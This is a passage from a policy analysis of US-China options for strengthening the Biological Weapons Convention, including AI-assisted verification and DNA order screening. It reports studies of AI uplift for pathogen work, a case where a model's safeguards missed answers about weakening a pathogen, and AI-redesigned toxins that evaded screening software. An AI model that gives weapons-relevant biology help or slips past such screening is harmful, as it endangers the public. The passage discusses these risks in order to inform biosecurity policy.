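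That year Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's biological sites. Teams went to civilian laboratories and drug factories in all three countries, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits stopped. The US State Department (2025), in its yearly report on arms control compliance, still judges that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. The visits are a useful precedent for Washington and Beijing because they needed no new treaty, but they also show that a government can open many sites and keep the important ones closed.

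In the 1990s, BWC members tried to fix the treaty's lack of inspections. According to Responsible Statecraft, they spent seven years negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspicious sites. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American officials said that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets.

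The objection had some force. Two months later the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. Officials called the project defensive, but an inspector who found it would have had little evidence of that beyond their word.

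Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and methods serve medicine and weapons. James Lewis recalls that governments once even considered restricting breweries. His example of how badly remote detection can fail is the American attack on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, which relied on satellite images and a soil sample. (He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but Washington suspected nerve gas.)

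### The talks in Geneva

Members took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group failed to finish its work in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of that month's annual meeting. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure probably overstates their progress, since negotiators usually leave the hardest passages until last.

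Trade was one of the unsettled questions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others defended their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. The treaty's Article X promises cooperation on peaceful biology, but Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that each member decides for itself what this requires. The dispute resembles the one between the United States and China over chips, and Beijing has long objected to Western export controls on biological equipment.

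The group met again on 7 December 2026, with five working days left in its mandate. In a video message that day, UN secretary-general António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty has no permanent body to follow new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

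Even if the Geneva talks succeeded, inspections would not start soon, because the December 2025 draft proposed a further working group to develop verification measures, some of which might be binding. The talks work by consensus, so Russia or Iran could block a text that the United States and China both supported. The two governments would do well to support the talks without waiting for their outcome.

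### Accusations and evidence

American and Chinese officials accuse each other of hiding biological work, and the accusations are often firmer than the public evidence for them.

| Allegation | Who makes it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China had a weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s | US State Department; China denies it | The department names two sites and several agents but publishes no documents |
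| Chinese military research on toxins may have weapons uses | US State Department | Chinese institutes study marine toxins that China's treaty declarations omit; nothing public shows a weapons purpose |
| The US military does suspicious work at Fort Detrick and in laboratories abroad | China's foreign ministry | Washington openly funds disease laboratories abroad; nothing public shows weapons work |
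| Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan | The White House | China has withheld data, but nobody has shown that the laboratory had the virus before the outbreak |
| Covid-19 may have started in the United States | China's government | A few blood tests hint at early infections but could be false positives |

The State Department's April 2025 report finds Russia and North Korea "in violation" of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). On China, the department expresses only "concerns" about recent research, and says it lacks the information to judge whether China eliminated its old programme. China joined the BWC in 1984, so weapons it made and destroyed before then would not have violated the treaty, but a programme that ran to the late 1980s would have.

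Newspapers can miss these distinctions. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that China's military "is using" AI in its toxin research. The report says only that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools for work that might help a weapons programme, a description that also fits any country with good biologists.

Marine toxins are a typical dual-use problem. Doctors treat severe pain with a drug based on sea snail venom, so a military hospital might study such toxins for legitimate reasons. Beijing could ease some of the suspicion by adding this research to the declarations it has filed every year since 1989, but it has been reluctant even to discuss the subject. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials missed a video meeting with the Americans on compliance in 2020 and blamed technical problems, and The Washington Times (2022) reported that they refused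 to meet in 2021. Restarting those meetings would be a modest first request.

China's foreign ministry has repeatedly called on Washington to let international investigators into Fort Detrick, the army's main biodefence centre. In 2022 it also took up Russian claims about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Russia took those claims to the UN Security Council that October, the first time any country had made a formal complaint there under the BWC. When the Council voted in November, only China joined Russia in supporting an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

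China has a fairer complaint about 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and ended the negotiations. China says it wants a binding protocol with verification, but nobody has tested how far it would open its own military laboratories to inspectors.

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 makes negotiation harder. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as fact, and twelve days later the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization (WHO) found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because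 China had not supplied the early virus sequences and the information about the Wuhan laboratories that it had requested.

A laboratory accident would not by itself breach the BWC. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the COVID-19 virus as a weapon, so if it did escape from a laboratory, that was a safety failure. Still, Chinese officials are likely to see any American proposal on laboratory openness as another investigation of Wuhan, and American officials will see a refusal as concealment. Negotiators could try to agree on rules for future accidents and leave the origin of the pandemic to scientists.

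### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC and would develop an AI system for verification "that everyone can trust". He introduced the idea by blaming the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House issued no plan. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel, who urged diplomats to use the president's interest while it lasted.

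Not much followed. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he added that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing call for new thinking on verification did not mention AI. The United States submitted no working paper to the negotiators. In March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate that he wanted the system "in the very near term" (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a design or a trial.

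A modest version of AI verification could still be useful. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests a one-year voluntary trial in which software would compare governments' declarations with scientific papers, budgets and purchases. A sudden drop in publications from a busy laboratory, for instance, might justify questioning the government. Human analysts would review each result, and the government could reply.

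The system would lack data where they were most needed. In 2025, 113 countries filed declarations, but 74 of them kept theirs restricted. If the system had access only to the other 39, it would have reports from about a fifth of the treaty's members, and most of the questions it raised would be about countries that had been open.

False alarms would be another problem, because illegal programmes are rare. Suppose that 10 laboratories out of 10,000 were hiding weapons work, and the software caught nine of them but also flagged 1% of the honest ones. About 100 of its warnings would be false, and only about one in twelve would be correct. That would be accurate enough for choosing which questions to ask in private, but not for accusing a government in public.

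### Does AI help people make pathogens?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. AI models do very well on written biology tests, but the best experiment in a real laboratory found little benefit from using them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes that experiment. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both tried harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five in the other group (about 7%).

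The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated overall that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI hurt) to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but does little to rule out a moderate one. It also used models that are well over a year old.

Results from written exercises are more worrying. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63%. Anthropic released that model with stricter safeguards. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's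 o3 model scored 44%.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that laboratory work takes practical skill as well as good advice. A beginner with an excellent plan can still contaminate every sample. The difference may shrink as models get better at diagnosing such mistakes, so researchers should repeat the laboratory trial with current models.

AI companies have also begun to report actual attempts at misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support weapons development, and Google described a user who tried to write a guide to making a biological weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In one of Anthropic's cases, the safeguards did not block the answers because the research was about weakening a pathogen, as vaccine makers do. Neither company's report shows that anyone built a weapon.

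Lewis thinks people exaggerate the danger, because biological weapons are easier to make than to use and may infect the attacker's own side. These drawbacks give most governments good reason to avoid them, but are less likely to deter a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Such groups also gain the most from expert advice from AI, since a state can hire specialists. Washington and Beijing therefore have more to gain from cooperating against terrorists than from policing each other's use of AI in biology.

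### What the two governments could do together

In February 2026, after unofficial talks, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) set out a shared agenda in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. The statement is about preventing misuse by people outside government and does not mention either country's alleged weapons work. That omission probably made agreement possible. The table covers four measures the governments could take up.

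| Measure | What each side could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Whether companies stop test orders | DNA that a government makes for itself |
| Laboratory safety standards | Equipment, training and accident records | What the research is for |
| Outbreak notification | Infections in travellers, published virus sequences | Often, how the outbreak began |
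| Shared tests of AI models | How released models answer | Models that a company or army keeps private |

**Screening of DNA orders.** Biologists often begin a project by ordering custom DNA from a company. Many companies voluntarily screen these orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is, but some don't. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) want screening to be mandatory. American rules from 2024 covered only buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise them.

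Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best candidate for an early agreement. A customer whom American companies turn away can try a Chinese one, so a rule in both countries would protect each better than a rule in only one. The two governments could check compliance by authorising test orders to companies in both countries and comparing how many got through, without sending anyone into a laboratory. Vaccine developers order some of the same sequences a terrorist would, so companies would have to screen the customer as well as the DNA.

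The software also needs regular updates. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The researchers helped update the programs, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A joint rule based on a fixed list of sequences would soon be out of date.

**Laboratory safety standards.** The two governments could agree on minimum standards for laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, then each let the other visit one of its civilian laboratories. American and Chinese scientists have worked together on this before. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists.

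Visitors could inspect the air filters, watch a training session and read the accident log, but they would learn much less about why the laboratory was doing its research. Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that laboratories can clean up quickly and have trade secrets to protect. Visits would therefore make accidents less likely without proving that either country was complying with the BWC. Wuhan and Fort Detrick would be poor places to start, because a safety visit to either would become a search for evidence.

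NTI and CACDA also agree that nobody should ever create *mirror life*, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Nobody can make them yet, so a joint pledge would not require either country to give up a weapon or an industry.

**Outbreak notification.** WHO rules require governments to report serious outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. But the United States left WHO in January 2026, and the remaining members were still negotiating in September over how to share samples of dangerous germs, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Washington and Beijing could promise to tell each other directly about any unexplained cluster of severe disease and any laboratory accident that might have infected someone.

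Each country could partly check the other by testing arriving passengers and aircraft waste water, which can reveal an outbreak that a government has not announced. It would be harder to learn where the outbreak came from. The government in Moscow took thirteen years to admit the source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The new AI incident channel would be a poor substitute for a health channel, because a report of an unusual pneumonia should go to doctors. Yang reports that, by several accounts, the AI channel was at first just an open line between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He, with no standing technical staff.

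The US and Chinese governments can compare how they test general AI models, but people could learn something dangerous from a very good set of biology test questions. Officials would have to share their methods and overall scores and keep the questions secret.

The talks should also cover specialised models that learn from DNA instead of text. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) treats these tools separately from general models. A limit on compute would miss them. Training Evo 2, a leading DNA model released in 2025, took about 2% of the 10^26-operation limit discussed earlier. Its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. The two governments could ask their own laboratories to do the same, but neither could easily check what data the other's military had used.
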